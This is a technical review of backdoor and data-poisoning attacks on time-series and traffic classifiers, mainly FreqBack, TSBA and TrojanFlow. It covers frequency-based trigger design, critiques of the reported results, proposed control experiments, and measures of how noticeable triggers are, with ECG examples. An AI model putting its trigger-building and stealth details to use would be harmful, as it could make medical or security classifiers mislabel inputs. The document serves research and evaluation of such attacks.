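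TrojanFlow's changes are extremely small. If packets average 500 bytes, an overhead of 0.02% is equivalent to one extra byte on every tenth packet. A classifier might recognise such changes if certain exact sizes are common in clean traffic but sizes one byte larger are rare. The trigger would then resemble the one in BadNets, a bright pixel in a normally dark corner of the image. Ning and colleagues instead suggest that joint training moves the triggered samples into a distinct region of the classifier's internal representation. They did not test whether the exact byte counts matter.

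Rounding blocks the gradient, because a tiny change in *m* usually leaves the rounded value the same, and the paper's published algorithm includes no step to get around this. The paper also reports results for a second task, identifying traffic from virtual private networks. All six success rates for packet-size classifiers are identical to those for the first task, even though the clean accuracies differ. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so these six figures should not count as additional evidence.

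TrojanFlow also has a second version that alters the bytes inside individual packets, with a success rate of 99.8% and a clean accuracy of 98.8% on the ten applications. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), a later paper on backdoors in network traffic models, overlooks this version when it says that TrojanFlow focuses on poisoning packet sizes. The second version may be harder to use in practice. A recipient can easily remove padding from the end of a packet, but TrojanFlow does not explain how the recipient would restore altered bytes within the encrypted content.

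## Triggers fitted to the frequencies a model relies on

TimeTrojan and TSBA build a trigger as a list of changes to the values of a series. FreqBack, the attack by Huang and colleagues, builds it as a combination of waves and favours the frequencies to which the classifier is most sensitive. The attack was very successful in their experiments. Huang and colleagues also claim that earlier attacks were weak because their triggers disturbed the wrong frequencies, but the results support this explanation much less than they support the attack's effectiveness.

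### The discrete Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves, each of which completes a whole number of cycles over the length of the series. For *T* values *x*₀ to *x*ₜ₌ₜ₋₁, numbered from zero, the coefficient for frequency *k* is

*X*ₖ = Σ *x*ₜ e^(−2π*ikt*/*T*), summed over all *T* time steps

Each coefficient is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the wave and its angle gives the phase. The inverse transform recovers the original series exactly.

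For example, the series (3, 1, −1, 1) has the coefficients (4, 4, 0, 4). The first coefficient divided by four is the average of the series, 1. The second and fourth together describe one slow wave, (2, 0, −2, 0). The third is for the fastest possible wave, which switches between up and down at every step, and it is 0 because the series doesn't contain that wave. Adding the average to the slow wave gives the original series. In a longer series, the coefficients pair up in the same way, so the lowest frequencies are at both ends of the list and the highest are in the middle.

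Suppose an attacker adds the ripple (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). This changes all four values of the series but only the third coefficient, which rises from 0 to 2. If the attacker instead adds 1 to the first value alone, all four coefficients increase by 1. A smooth wave along the whole series can therefore occupy a single frequency, while a short, abrupt trigger spreads over many.

### The frequency heatmap

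A frequency heatmap shows how much adding a wave of each frequency to a classifier's inputs reduces its performance. The idea comes from image recognition, where Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, added one wave pattern at a time to test images and recorded the error rate. Hammoud and Ghanem, in *Check Your Other Door!*, used such heatmaps to place backdoor triggers at the frequencies to which image classifiers were most sensitive.

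For a time series classifier, Huang and colleagues compute the sensitivity to frequency *k* as

*S*ₖ = average of ℓ(*f*(*x* + *λu*ₖ), *y*) − ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)

where *u*ₖ is a wave of that frequency, *λ* sets its strength, and the average covers the clean training series. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class of a heartbeat a probability of 0.9, so the loss is about 0.11. If a slow wave lowers the probability to 0.6, the loss rises to 0.51. If a fast wave of the same strength lowers it only to 0.88, the loss rises to 0.13. The sensitivity for this heartbeat is then about 0.4 at the low frequency and 0.02 at the high one.

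A complete heatmap requires testing every frequency on every series. ECG5000 has 500 training heartbeats of 140 values each, so its heatmap takes up to 70,000 evaluations, which a graphics processor can run in parallel.

In the heatmaps for RacketSports, the recurrent networks (BiRNN and LSTM) are more sensitive to low frequencies, while the convolutional and attention-based networks are more sensitive to middle and high ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that sensitivity correlates strongly with architecture, but it probably depends on other things too. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the sensitivity of image networks varied with the dataset and the training method as well as the architecture. Yin and colleagues made an image network much less sensitive to high frequencies by adding random noise to its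 training images.

The heatmap also omits information an attacker needs. It measures the loss on the correct class, so it shows which frequencies disrupt the classifier but not which ones lead it to a particular target class. It also omits phase, although a wave that raises the peak of a heartbeat may have a different effect from one of the same frequency that lowers it. Yin and colleagues chose the sign of each wave at random, whereas the FreqBack formula always adds waves with the same sign.

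### How FreqBack makes a trigger

The attacker controls training and has the training data and the model. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker estimates the heatmap of the current classifier.
2. For each series to be poisoned, the attacker optimises a set of frequency coefficients *q* and converts them into a trigger with the inverse transform, *p* = *F*⁻¹(*q*).
3. The attacker fine-tunes the classifier on clean and triggered series.
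4. The attacker returns to the first step with the updated classifier. The experiments used three rounds.

At test time, the attacker optimises a new trigger for each series against the finished model. For a univariate series, the optimisation minimises

ℓ(*f*(*x* + *p*), *t*) + *α*‖*S* − *q*‖² + *β*(‖*q*‖² + ‖*p*‖²)

The first term is the loss for the target class *t*. The second is small when the trigger's coefficients resemble the heatmap *S*, and for a multivariate series it is an average over the channels. The third penalises the size of the trigger in both frequency and time. The constants *α* and *β* set the weights of the last two terms.

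The two size penalties are nearly redundant. The squared values of the ripple in the earlier example add up to 1 in time and 4 in frequency, and for any real-valued series this ratio depends only on the series' length. Using both penalties is therefore mostly equivalent to changing the weight of one. That penalty limits the trigger's total energy but sets no maximum for the change to any one value.

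The heatmap term compares *S*, a rise in loss, with *q*, the strength of a wave, although these are different kinds of quantity. As a result, the term affects the trigger's size as well as its mix of frequencies. If every value in the heatmap doubled, the term would favour a trigger twice as large.

The same objective can produce a fixed trigger. For its experiments, *TimeGuard* adapts FreqBack to forecasting models by using a heatmap to guide the optimisation of one trigger for all inputs.

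### Results with random targets

Huang and colleagues tested FreqBack on the same eight datasets, with the same five classifiers and random targets, as TSBA. They also compared it with the static noise segment, JSMA and two other gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD. FGSM changes the series in one step, in the direction that most lowers the target-class loss. PGD takes repeated smaller steps. Both limited the size of the change to 0.3.

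The table gives averages over the five classifiers. The last row averages the eight datasets.

| Dataset | Attack success, static noise | FGSM | JSMA | PGD | FreqBack | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, FreqBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 71.0% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 83.8% | 83.7% |
| Climate | 85.3% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 86.3% | 96.3% | 93.3% | 94.3% |
| Stock | 56.3% | 77.5% | 81.8% | 88.8% | 98.2% | 39.8% | 36.5% |
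| ElectricDevices | 86.4% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 74.2% | 98.6% | 68.7% | 66.9% |
| Epilepsy | 63.3% | 43.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 94.2% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| RacketSports | 71.5% | 45.3% | 82.3% | 73.8% | 93.1% | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| UWave | 44.8% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 62.0% | 91.1% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| Eye | 85.0% | 87.0% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Average | 70.4% | 58.7% | 71.5% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 80.0% | 78.8% |

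FreqBack had the highest average on every dataset. Its advantage over PGD ranged from 0.2 percentage points on Eye to 29 on UWave. It also reduced clean accuracy less, by an average of 1.2 points compared with 5.0 for PGD. Its largest reduction was 3.3 points on Stock, slightly more than the "less than 3%" that Huang and colleagues state for all datasets. The Stock result has little practical meaning because there is little reason to attack a three-class classifier with an accuracy of 39.8%.

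Individual results were less uniform. FreqBack's success rate was 73.9% for the LSTM on UWave, and between 77.0% and 83.6% for the plain CNN on four datasets. With the CNN on Climate, Epilepsy and UWave, the static noise segment had a higher success rate (98.9% to 100%) than FreqBack, but it reduced clean accuracy more.

With one target for all triggered series, FreqBack's average success rate rose to 99.3%, against 95.6% for TSBA.

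All these attacks used 50% backdoor data. Attackers typically poison only a small portion, according to *BadTime*, and even Jiang and colleagues used only 10%. The results are relevant to a dishonest training service, which can choose any rate, but they don't show how well FreqBack would work at 10% or 1%.

An attacker who can only poison data would face another difficulty besides a lower rate. FreqBack needs a heatmap of the victim's model, but that model does not exist yet when the attacker prepares the poisoned samples. The attacker could use a substitute model. However, if architectures differ in their sensitivities as much as Huang and colleagues find, a trigger fitted to a substitute LSTM would be a poor match for a victim's CNN.

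### Whether a frequency mismatch makes attacks weak

Huang and colleagues say the "root cause" of earlier attacks' weakness is that their triggers don't match the frequencies the model is sensitive to. Their main example is the BiRNN on RacketSports. The heatmap shows that this network is most sensitive to low frequencies, while the static and PGD triggers mainly disturb middle frequencies and the TSBA triggers middle and high ones.

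But two of the three attacks worked well in this example. The static trigger succeeded on 85.3% of series and PGD on 93.4%. TSBA succeeded on only 21.3%, but its generator does not receive the random target. With a single target, TSBA reached 91.1% on the same network and dataset.

The static trigger is made the same way for every model, so its success rates can also be compared across classifiers. If it fails because its frequencies don't match those the model relies on, its middle-frequency noise should work better on the CNN than on the BiRNN. On RacketSports, however, it succeeded 32.8% of the time on the CNN and 85.3% on the BiRNN. Over all eight datasets, it averaged 92.8% on the TCN, 76.1% on the CNN, 75.2% on the BiRNN, 58.0% on the LSTM and 50.2% on DynamicConv. The TCN's high average fits the mismatch explanation, but DynamicConv's low one does not, since Huang and colleagues place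 that network among those sensitive to middle and high frequencies.

They also plotted FreqBack's triggers and found that their frequencies matched the heatmaps. The second term of the objective rewards this match, so finding it confirms that the optimisation worked but not that the match made the attack successful.

The ablation, in which Huang and colleagues removed only the heatmap term, is a better test. Average attack success was about 94.7% without the term and 95.3% with it. The difference on any one dataset was at most about 3 points, and on some datasets the attack did better without the term. On RacketSports, which has 61 test series, 3 points is about nine of the five classifiers' 305 predictions.

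FreqBack beat PGD by 14 points in the main results, so the heatmap term can account for only a small part of the lead. Results for TimeTrojan, which searches for values in the time domain and uses no heatmap, support the same conclusion. On the three datasets where Huang and colleagues tested both, TimeTrojan averaged 95.1% and FreqBack 94.5%. FreqBack preserved clean accuracy better, at 89.8% against 86.3%, and was thousands of times faster.

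A weaker form of the explanation could still be true. The target-class loss alone might lead the optimisation to the sensitive frequencies, so triggers made without the heatmap term would still largely match the heatmaps. Comparing those triggers with the heatmaps would test this. Another test would be to confine the trigger to frequencies that a given model ignores. Two other versions in the ablation come close to this by perturbing only low or only high frequencies, but their results are averaged over all five classifiers, which combines recurrent networks, where low frequencies should work, with convolutional networks, where they should not.

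Matching the strengths of the frequencies may also be too crude a goal. Yin and colleagues trained an image network on random noise with the same average frequency profile as fog. The training made the network more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the foggiest images fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The noise and the fog evidently affected the network differently despite having the same profile.

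### Other possible reasons for FreqBack's success

A plain gradient step of a given size on the target-class loss changes the series in the same way whether it is taken on frequency coefficients or on time steps, provided the Fourier transform preserves lengths, so working with frequencies gives such a step no advantage. This follows from a proof by Krishnamachari and colleagues that, under the same condition, the gradient with respect to the frequency coefficients is the Fourier transform of the ordinary gradient. They note that this also holds for time series.

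Any benefit must come from other parts of the procedure, such as the starting point, the penalties, or an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each coefficient. PGD in its usual form moves every value up or down by the same amount at each step, which discards the relative sizes of the gradient's components. FreqBack can instead concentrate its changes in a few strong waves. A more thorough search also helps, since under the same limit PGD's 20 steps raised average success from FGSM's 58.7% to 81.8% without any information about frequencies.

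The size of the triggers is another possible reason, because FreqBack has no equivalent of PGD's hard limit. Huang and colleagues plotted the frequencies of the triggers for one classifier on each of five datasets. The highest marks on the axes give a rough idea of how strong the largest waves were:

| Dataset and classifier | Highest axis mark, PGD | Highest axis mark, FreqBack | Attack success, PGD | Attack success, FreqBack |
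|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, CNN | 2 | 2 | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Climate, CNN | 4 | 15 | 46.3% | 81.3% |
| Stock, TCN | 0.6 | 4 | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Eye, LSTM | 0.2 | 1.5 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Epilepsy, BiRNN | 0.6 | 0.0015 | 83.6% | 100.0% |

On Climate, FreqBack's much stronger waves could explain its higher success rate. On Synthetic, the two attacks used waves of similar strength and did about equally well. On Epilepsy, however, FreqBack succeeded every time with a far smaller trigger. A fair comparison would give both methods the same limit on total energy and on the largest change.

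Repeated retraining probably contributes to the high success rates too. As with TSBA, each round strengthens the classifier's response to the current triggers, so the next search starts from a classifier that is easier to control. But every attack in the comparison had three rounds, so retraining alone cannot explain why FreqBack did better than PGD. Retraining could help FreqBack more if its triggers change less from round to round, or if they have more in common across series, so that the classifier learns a more general rule.

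The difference in success rates between training and test data is consistent with such a rule. On Epilepsy, PGD's success rate fell from 98.3% on the training series to 79.6% on the test series, while FreqBack's fell only from 97.4% to 94.2%. On RacketSports, the rates fell from 92.4% to 73.8% for PGD and from 96.4% to 93.1% for FreqBack. Huang and colleagues credit the heatmap for FreqBack's smaller drops, but the comparison does not include FreqBack without the heatmap term.

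## When a sample-specific trigger is only an adversarial example

To make a FreqBack trigger, an attacker searches for changes to one series that lead one classifier to assign it to the target class. The same search on an unpoisoned classifier would produce an adversarial example. If the search succeeds as often on an unpoisoned classifier as on the poisoned one, a high attack success rate does not show that the poisoned classifier learned a backdoor.

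Fixed triggers rarely work as adversarial examples, because an untampered classifier is unlikely to link a burst of noise in a heartbeat with the attacker's chosen label. The usual measures therefore suit them. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, judges an attack by its clean accuracy and attack success rate, neither of which involves testing triggered inputs on an untampered model. It also notes that most attacks use triggers that do not depend on the input. Nguyen and Tran remark that input-aware triggers are hard to tell from adversarial noise. They count this as an advantage for the attacker, but it also makes the success rate harder to interpret.

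Adversarial searches work on untampered time series classifiers. Dong and colleagues used one to make their pseudo-data, moving unrelated series towards every class of a clean model with 50 PGD steps of 0.01 and no other limit on the change. Ordinary adversarial attacks can also shape their perturbations by frequency, so this is not a sign of a backdoor. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that confines its changes to high frequencies and to short stretches of the signal that help identify its class.

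### How the triggers depend on the classifier

In the test stage of FreqBack's published algorithm, the attacker computes a new heatmap from the fully trained classifier and the labelled test set, then optimises a trigger for each test series against that classifier. The attacker could follow the same procedure with a classifier that has no backdoor.

The heatmap measures the loss on the correct class, so computing it on test data requires the test labels. An attacker who intercepts a new heartbeat would not have its label, but could reuse a heatmap from the training data. The test labels probably had little effect on the results, because the heatmap averages over the whole test set and removing the heatmap term barely changed attack success.

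The same doubt applies to the attacks that Huang and colleagues used for comparison. FGSM, PGD and JSMA are standard methods for making adversarial examples, and TimeTrojan also searches for each trigger against the current classifier.

TSBA's generator produces triggers without a new search for each test series. But when the attacker controls training, the generator is trained to lower the target-class loss of the same classifier that the experimenter later tests. The same training against an untampered classifier would produce a generator of adversarial examples.

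TSBA's success is harder to attribute to adversarial examples when the attacker only poisons data. The victim trains a new classifier, so the triggers cannot depend on the exact weights of the attacker's copy. But adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another trained on similar data. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had the victim's entire training set, which makes transfer more likely.

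### Three controls

| Control | What the experimenter does | Evidence for a learned backdoor | Evidence for adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-model control | Gives the same triggered series to a classifier trained without poisoned samples | The clean classifier rarely outputs the target class | The clean classifier outputs the target class about as often as the poisoned one |
| Cross-trigger test | Adds the trigger made for one series to another series | Borrowed triggers work on the poisoned classifier but not on a clean one | Borrowed triggers fail, although they also fail with some backdoors |
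| Frozen-generator test | Fixes the generator, trains several clean and several poisoned classifiers independently, and gives them all the same triggered series | The poisoned classifiers output the target class much more often | Both groups output the target class about equally often |

If a search fitted the triggers to the poisoned classifier, a low success rate in the clean-model control can be misleading. The triggers may fail on the clean classifier only because its weights are different, and a new search might easily find others that work on it. Tests of FreqBack should therefore also repeat the search against the clean classifier, with the same number of steps and the same limit on trigger size.

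The cross-trigger test comes from Nguyen and Tran, who wanted to show that their triggers were not reusable. Their classifiers correctly labelled 95.3% of handwritten digits and 96.8% of traffic signs that carried another image's trigger. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors, also says that a sample-specific trigger should fail on other samples.

Without the training step that penalises reusable triggers, accuracy on images carrying a trigger made for another image fell to about 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Borrowed triggers then worked on nearly every image. Clean accuracy and attack success did not change, so the attack success rate alone could not distinguish a backdoor with reusable triggers from one whose triggers are specific to each image.

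A trigger from a strict sample-specific backdoor and an ordinary adversarial perturbation can both fail on other inputs, so the cross-trigger test needs a clean classifier for comparison. If triggers made for other inputs also work on the clean classifier, they are universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that make an untampered model misclassify many inputs.

The frozen-generator test removes the advantage of fitting triggers to the classifier under test. Training several classifiers of each kind matters on small datasets, where results can vary widely between runs.

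### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 abnormal heartbeats and the target class is normal. The table gives two invented sets of results for the share of these beats that each classifier labels normal:

| Invented case | Clean classifier, no trigger | Clean classifier, with trigger | Poisoned classifier, no trigger | Poisoned classifier, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 10% | 5% | 95% |
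| B | 4% | 85% | 5% | 95% |

The attack success rate is 95% in both cases. In case A, the trigger raises the share of beats labeled normal by 6 percentage points on the clean classifier and by 90 on the poisoned one, so poisoning accounts for 84 points. In case B, poisoning accounts for only 9 points, and most of the attack would have worked on the clean classifier. The columns without a trigger are necessary because a classifier that labels every beat normal would also have a 100% attack success rate, even if the trigger had no effect.

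Poisoning still has an effect in case B. Of the 1,000 triggers, 150 fail on the clean classifier, and at least 100 of those 150 work on the poisoned one.

Even with these figures, the experimenter could not tell which weakness a particular trigger exploits. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes this problem in backdoored image classifiers. Targeted PGD often reached the backdoor's target class, but a network can misclassify a cat as a dog either through the backdoor or through the features it normally uses to recognise dogs. The researchers therefore used the network's internal features to guide the search towards the backdoor. They also warn that a classifier may contain a backdoor even if ordinary adversarial attacks do not reach the backdoor's target class.

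### What researchers have tested

Huang et al. and Jiang et al. report none of the three controls in their main text or appendices. Dong et al. report the clean accuracy of their untampered classifiers but not how those classifiers respond to the triggers.

Running the clean-model control for FreqBack would have taken roughly 70 minutes. Huang and colleagues had already trained clean classifiers, and they state that optimising a trigger typically takes less than 0.1 seconds per series. The control would have repeated this search for all five classifiers on the 8,455 series in their eight test sets.

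*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports this control for images. The researchers computed targeted adversarial perturbations on a substitute model, using ten PGD steps and changing each pixel by at most 3% of its range. They then tested them on two PreResNet18 classifiers, one clean and one trained with 1% poisoned data.

| Substitute model | Attack success, clean classifier | Attack success, poisoned classifier |
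|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.9% | 81.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.8% | 84.1% |
| ResNet18 | 61.4% | 96.8% |
| PreResNet18 | 75.5% | 96.5% |

Poisoning raised the success rate by an average of 34 percentage points, so these classifiers learned something from the poisoned samples. But the average success rate on the clean classifier was already more than half of that on the poisoned one. The clean rate was highest when the substitute had the same architecture as the classifier. FreqBack searches against the classifier itself, which should be even easier than using a substitute with the same architecture.

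For time series, the closest result to a frozen-generator test comes from Jiang and colleagues' universal generator, which never trained on the victim's data. It succeeded on 78.5% to 80.6% of series in ElectricDevices, which has seven classes, and on 68.6% to 75.1% in UWave, which has eight. A trigger that only confused a clean classifier would produce the target class about one time in seven or eight if the errors were spread evenly. The errors could all happen to fall into the target class, but this is unlikely for three classifiers on both datasets. The victim's classifiers therefore probably learned a backdoor, although only a test on clean classifiers would show how much of the success rate the backdoor explains.

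The argument is weaker for datasets with two classes, because any perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel a series from the non-target class also produces the target label.

Some fixed-trigger experiments have a built-in control. In Huang and colleagues' static attack, an untampered classifier could match the noise segments to their labels only by chance, so the high success rate on ElectricDevices must come from training. Random targets do not provide this control for FreqBack, because the attacker gives the target label to the trigger search.

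Dong and colleagues' ablation on ECG5000 suggests the same thing, since their fixed trigger rarely worked on LSTMFCN unless they froze the batch normalisation layers during training.

### The gap between training and test series

FreqBack lost much less attack success than PGD between training and test series. The table sets these losses beside those for static noise and for clean accuracy, in percentage points averaged over the five classifiers:

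| Attack | Epilepsy, attack success | Epilepsy, clean accuracy | RacketSports, attack success | RacketSports, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static noise | 15.7 | 9.5 | 19.4 | 19.5 |
| PGD | 18.7 | 10.9 | 18.6 | 22.7 |
| FreqBack | 3.2 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 16.7 |

The static attack does not search at test time, so its gap indicates how much the classifiers relied on memorised training series. FreqBack's small gap is harder to interpret. The classifiers may have learned a general response to certain waves, which would be a backdoor. Or the search may succeed on almost any series because it fits a new trigger to each one, even if the classifiers learned nothing that generalises. Either explanation could account for why, on RacketSports, FreqBack carried over to new series much better than the classifiers' ability to recognise racket strokes did.

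PGD also searches against the finished classifier, yet it lost almost 19 points on both datasets. On UWave, it succeeded on only 21.6% of test series with the LSTM, even after three rounds of poisoning. Such a search can therefore fail, so a real backdoor may contribute to FreqBack's results. But FreqBack's search differs from PGD's and has no hard limit on trigger size, so PGD's failures do not show how FreqBack would perform on a clean classifier.

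The training figures are also ambiguous. In the published algorithm, the attacker computes the training triggers before the last round of fine-tuning and the test triggers after it. Huang and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the training triggers for this comparison. If they did not, the training success rate partly measures how well the classifiers fitted triggers they had just been trained on.

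### Whether the distinction matters to an attacker

An attacker who wants an abnormal heartbeat to pass as normal may not care whether a backdoor causes the mistake, and the harm to the patient is the same either way. But if a clean classifier is almost as easy to fool, the attacker has little reason to tamper with training and risk discovery. Replacing a backdoored classifier with one from a trustworthy source removes the backdoor, but does not help much if the same search for a trigger also works on the replacement.

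Poisoning can still be worthwhile if it makes triggers more reliable. In the image experiment, it helped most when the substitute model had a different architecture from the victim's. This would greatly help an attacker without a copy of the victim's model, but FreqBack's experiments do not test that case because its search uses the finished classifier.

Poisoning may also allow smaller triggers. On Epilepsy, FreqBack succeeded on every test series with the BiRNN, using waves hundreds of times weaker than PGD's. A clean network would have to be extremely fragile to change its label after such a small change to the input, so retraining probably made this network more sensitive. To test this, an experimenter could find the smallest trigger that works on each series, first for the clean classifier and then for the poisoned one. If triggers typically had to change the signal by 8% of its range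 to fool the clean classifier but only 2% to fool the poisoned one (invented figures), poisoning would have made the attack much harder to notice, even if 10% changes fooled both equally often.

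## How stealthiness and naturalness are measured

A smaller trigger is usually harder to notice, but how much harder depends on who is looking and what they can compare it with. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen et al., 2026) measures ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers and distinguishes stealthiness from the traces that a particular measurement reveals. Stealthiness can't be measured directly, because nobody can list every possible way of detecting a backdoor. An attack that leaves a small trace by one measure can leave a large one by another.

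Image and speech researchers have measures that imitate human sight and hearing. *CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in models for tabular data, lists several of them and notes that tabular data has no accepted equivalent. Time series present a similar problem, because a pattern that looks odd in a plot of a heartbeat may be ordinary in a plot of a household's electricity use, and vice versa.

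### Who might notice the trigger

Someone who has exact digital copies of the original and altered series can reveal any trigger, however small, by subtracting one from the other. The size of the trigger matters only when the observer compares two plots by eye, or when noise or compression also makes the copies differ slightly.

An expert who sees only the altered series can't compare it with the original. A cardiologist, for example, judges whether an ECG trace could have come from a patient and a working monitor. A large change can pass if it resembles ordinary variation, and a small one can fail if it doesn't.

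An anomaly detector is software that learns what ordinary series look like and gives a high score to those that differ. It can examine far more data than a person, and it may respond to features that are invisible in a plot.

Checking whether each training series belongs to its stated class can expose an attacker who relabels poisoned samples, whatever the trigger looks like. For example, a premature ventricular beat with a faint ripple added as the trigger still looks like a premature ventricular beat, so the label "normal" is visibly wrong.

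In the earlier ECG5000 example, the attacker poisons 50 of the 500 training beats. If about 58% of those were already normal, the attacker has labeled about 21 abnormal beats "normal". A cardiologist reviewing 50 of the 500 beats at random would have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one of these. Even then, they might not suspect an attack, because the dataset's labels are not fully reliable.

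The threat model determines which people the attack must be hidden from. A victim who collects training data can check its labels, but one who downloads a finished model never sees the poisoned samples and can detect the attack only from the triggered series that arrive later.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker avoids the label check by poisoning only samples that already belong to the target class. This often, but not always, requires a larger change to the input. In the image experiments by Tajalli and colleagues, a clean-label attack called Narcissus changed CIFAR-10 test images by a Euclidean distance of 9.98, compared with 2.84 for BadNets. Another clean-label attack, Grond, changed them by only 1.62.

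### Measures of distance and shape

Let *x* be the original series, *x*′ the series with the trigger, and *p* = *x*′ − *x* the change at each of the *T* time steps.

- **Maximum change** is the largest |*p*ᵢ|.
- **Root mean square (RMS)** is √((*p*₁² + … + *p*ₜ²) / *T*), with the sum running over all *T* steps. It is a kind of average change that gives more weight to large values.
- **Euclidean distance** is the square root of the same sum without the division by *T*. It equals RMS multiplied by √*T*, so the two always rank triggers for series of one length in the same order.
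- **Dynamic time warping** compares the series after stretching or compressing them in time to match as well as possible.
- **Smoothness** concerns the successive differences *x*′ᵢ₊₁ − *x*′ᵢ. Researchers can report their average size or the largest one.
- **Spectral distance** compares the Fourier coefficients of the two series, for example by the Euclidean distance between the strengths of their waves.

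Dynamic time warping fills in a table whose entry for step *i* of one series and step *j* of the other is

*M*(*i*, *j*) = |*x*ᵢ − *x*′ⱼ| + min{*M*(*i*−1, *j*), *M*(*i*, *j*−1), *M*(*i*−1, *j*−1)}

The last entry, *M*(*T*, *T*), is the distance. For example, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) have a Euclidean distance of 1.41, but their dynamic time warping distance is 0 because the same spike comes one step earlier in the second series. Dynamic time warping suits recordings in which timing varies naturally. It is a poor measure if the trigger is itself a change in timing, because the distance can then miss the trigger.

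### Three triggers with the same RMS

Three different triggers could be added to one cycle of a sine wave that is sampled at 100 steps and runs between −1 and 1. The first adds a single spike of 1.0 where the wave crosses zero halfway through. The second adds 0.1 to every value, and the third alternately adds and subtracts 0.1 from one step to the next.

| Series | Maximum change | RMS | Sum of absolute changes | Largest step between neighbours | Average step between neighbours |
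|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean wave | – | – | – | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Single spike | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| Constant shift | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Alternating change | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

All three triggers have an RMS of 0.1, or 5% of the wave's range, and a Euclidean distance of 1, but they look very different on a plot. The spike is obvious. The shift leaves a perfect sine wave that is slightly too high, which an observer without the original would have no reason to question. The alternating change makes the smooth curve jagged.

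The spike's maximum change is ten times that of the other triggers, but its sum of absolute changes is a tenth of theirs. Tajalli and colleagues found that these two measures can also rank attacks on images in opposite orders. On CIFAR-10, the sum was 13.2 for the small BadNets patch and 230 for Blend, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. The largest change to any value was 0.81 for BadNets and 0.19 for Blend. Most of their measures of image change ranked attacks similarly, and maximum change was the main exception.

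Smoothness separates the three triggers better, but which trigger is least smooth still depends on the statistic. The spike has the largest single step, while the alternating change has the largest average step.

A spectral distance adds little to the Euclidean distance. If it includes phase, it is the Euclidean distance multiplied by a constant, and is exactly 10 for each trigger. If it compares only the amplitudes of the frequency components, it is 9.9 for the spike and 10 for the others. The triggers differ in which frequencies they change. The shift affects only frequency zero, the alternating change affects only the highest frequency, and the spike affects every frequency a little. A single total doesn't show this, so a report needs to include the spectrum itself or separate totals for low, middle and high frequencies.

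Dynamic time warping partly compensates for the 0.1 shift in value. Near the zero crossings, the wave changes by about 0.06 per step, so adding 0.1 has much the same effect as moving the wave one or two steps in time, which warping can undo. At the peak, warping can't remove the difference because the shifted wave reaches 1.1 and the clean wave never does.

Many systems also z-normalise a series before classifying it, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the shift, so the classifier receives the same input with and without that trigger, and the shift can't activate a backdoor. The other triggers survive, and the spike also changes every other value in the series. It raises the standard deviation by about 1%, which shrinks those values by about 1%, and it also moves them down slightly.

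The distance between a clean series and its triggered version can be misleading unless researchers say whether they measured it before or after normalisation. A person watching a monitor sees the series before normalisation, while the classifier sees it afterwards. Many datasets in the UCR archive are already normalised, so an experimenter who uses a constant shift as the trigger adds it after normalisation. A real system might remove that shift by normalising the series after the trigger is added.

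### How small TSBA's triggers are

The main published evidence on trigger stealthiness for time series classifiers concerns TSBA, which caps each change at 10% of the signal's range. Jiang and colleagues measured the RMS of the resulting triggers relative to the signal's amplitude. They also reported an RMS for the top 1% of values alone. The last column below, calculated from these two figures, is approximate because they are averages over many series.

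| Dataset | RMS, all values | RMS, top 1% | Share of the trigger's energy in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BirdChicken | 1.4% | 5.6% | 16% |
| ECG5000 | 1.1% | 4.4% | 16% |
| Earthquakes | 0.8% | 6.1% | 58% |
| ElectricDevices | 1.7% | 7.2% | 18% |
| Haptics | 2.1% | 4.9% | 5% |
| PowerCons | 1.6% | 6.4% | 16% |
| ShapeletSim | 1.2% | 3.9% | 11% |

Jiang and colleagues report an average of 2.1% over all 13 datasets. The seven datasets in the table average only 1.4%, so if the overall figure is right, the other six (Wine and the five multivariate datasets) average about 2.9%, which means their triggers were about twice as large.

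These triggers are small on average and much smaller than the cap allows, but the top-1% figures show that the changes are uneven. On Earthquakes, the top 1% of values account for more than half of the energy (the sum of squared changes). This is closer to a short burst than to the smooth, persistent pattern that Jiang and colleagues describe.

Whether a cardiologist would notice an RMS change of 1.1% depends on where in the heartbeat the change falls. If a heartbeat has a range of 1.5 millivolts, 1.1% is about 0.02 millivolts, which is hard to see on a normal printout. The 10% cap is 0.15 millivolts, about the height of a typical P wave, the small bump before the main spike that appears when the upper chambers of the heart contract. A trigger within the cap could in principle erase or create a P wave, which cardiologists use to recognise supraventricular beats.

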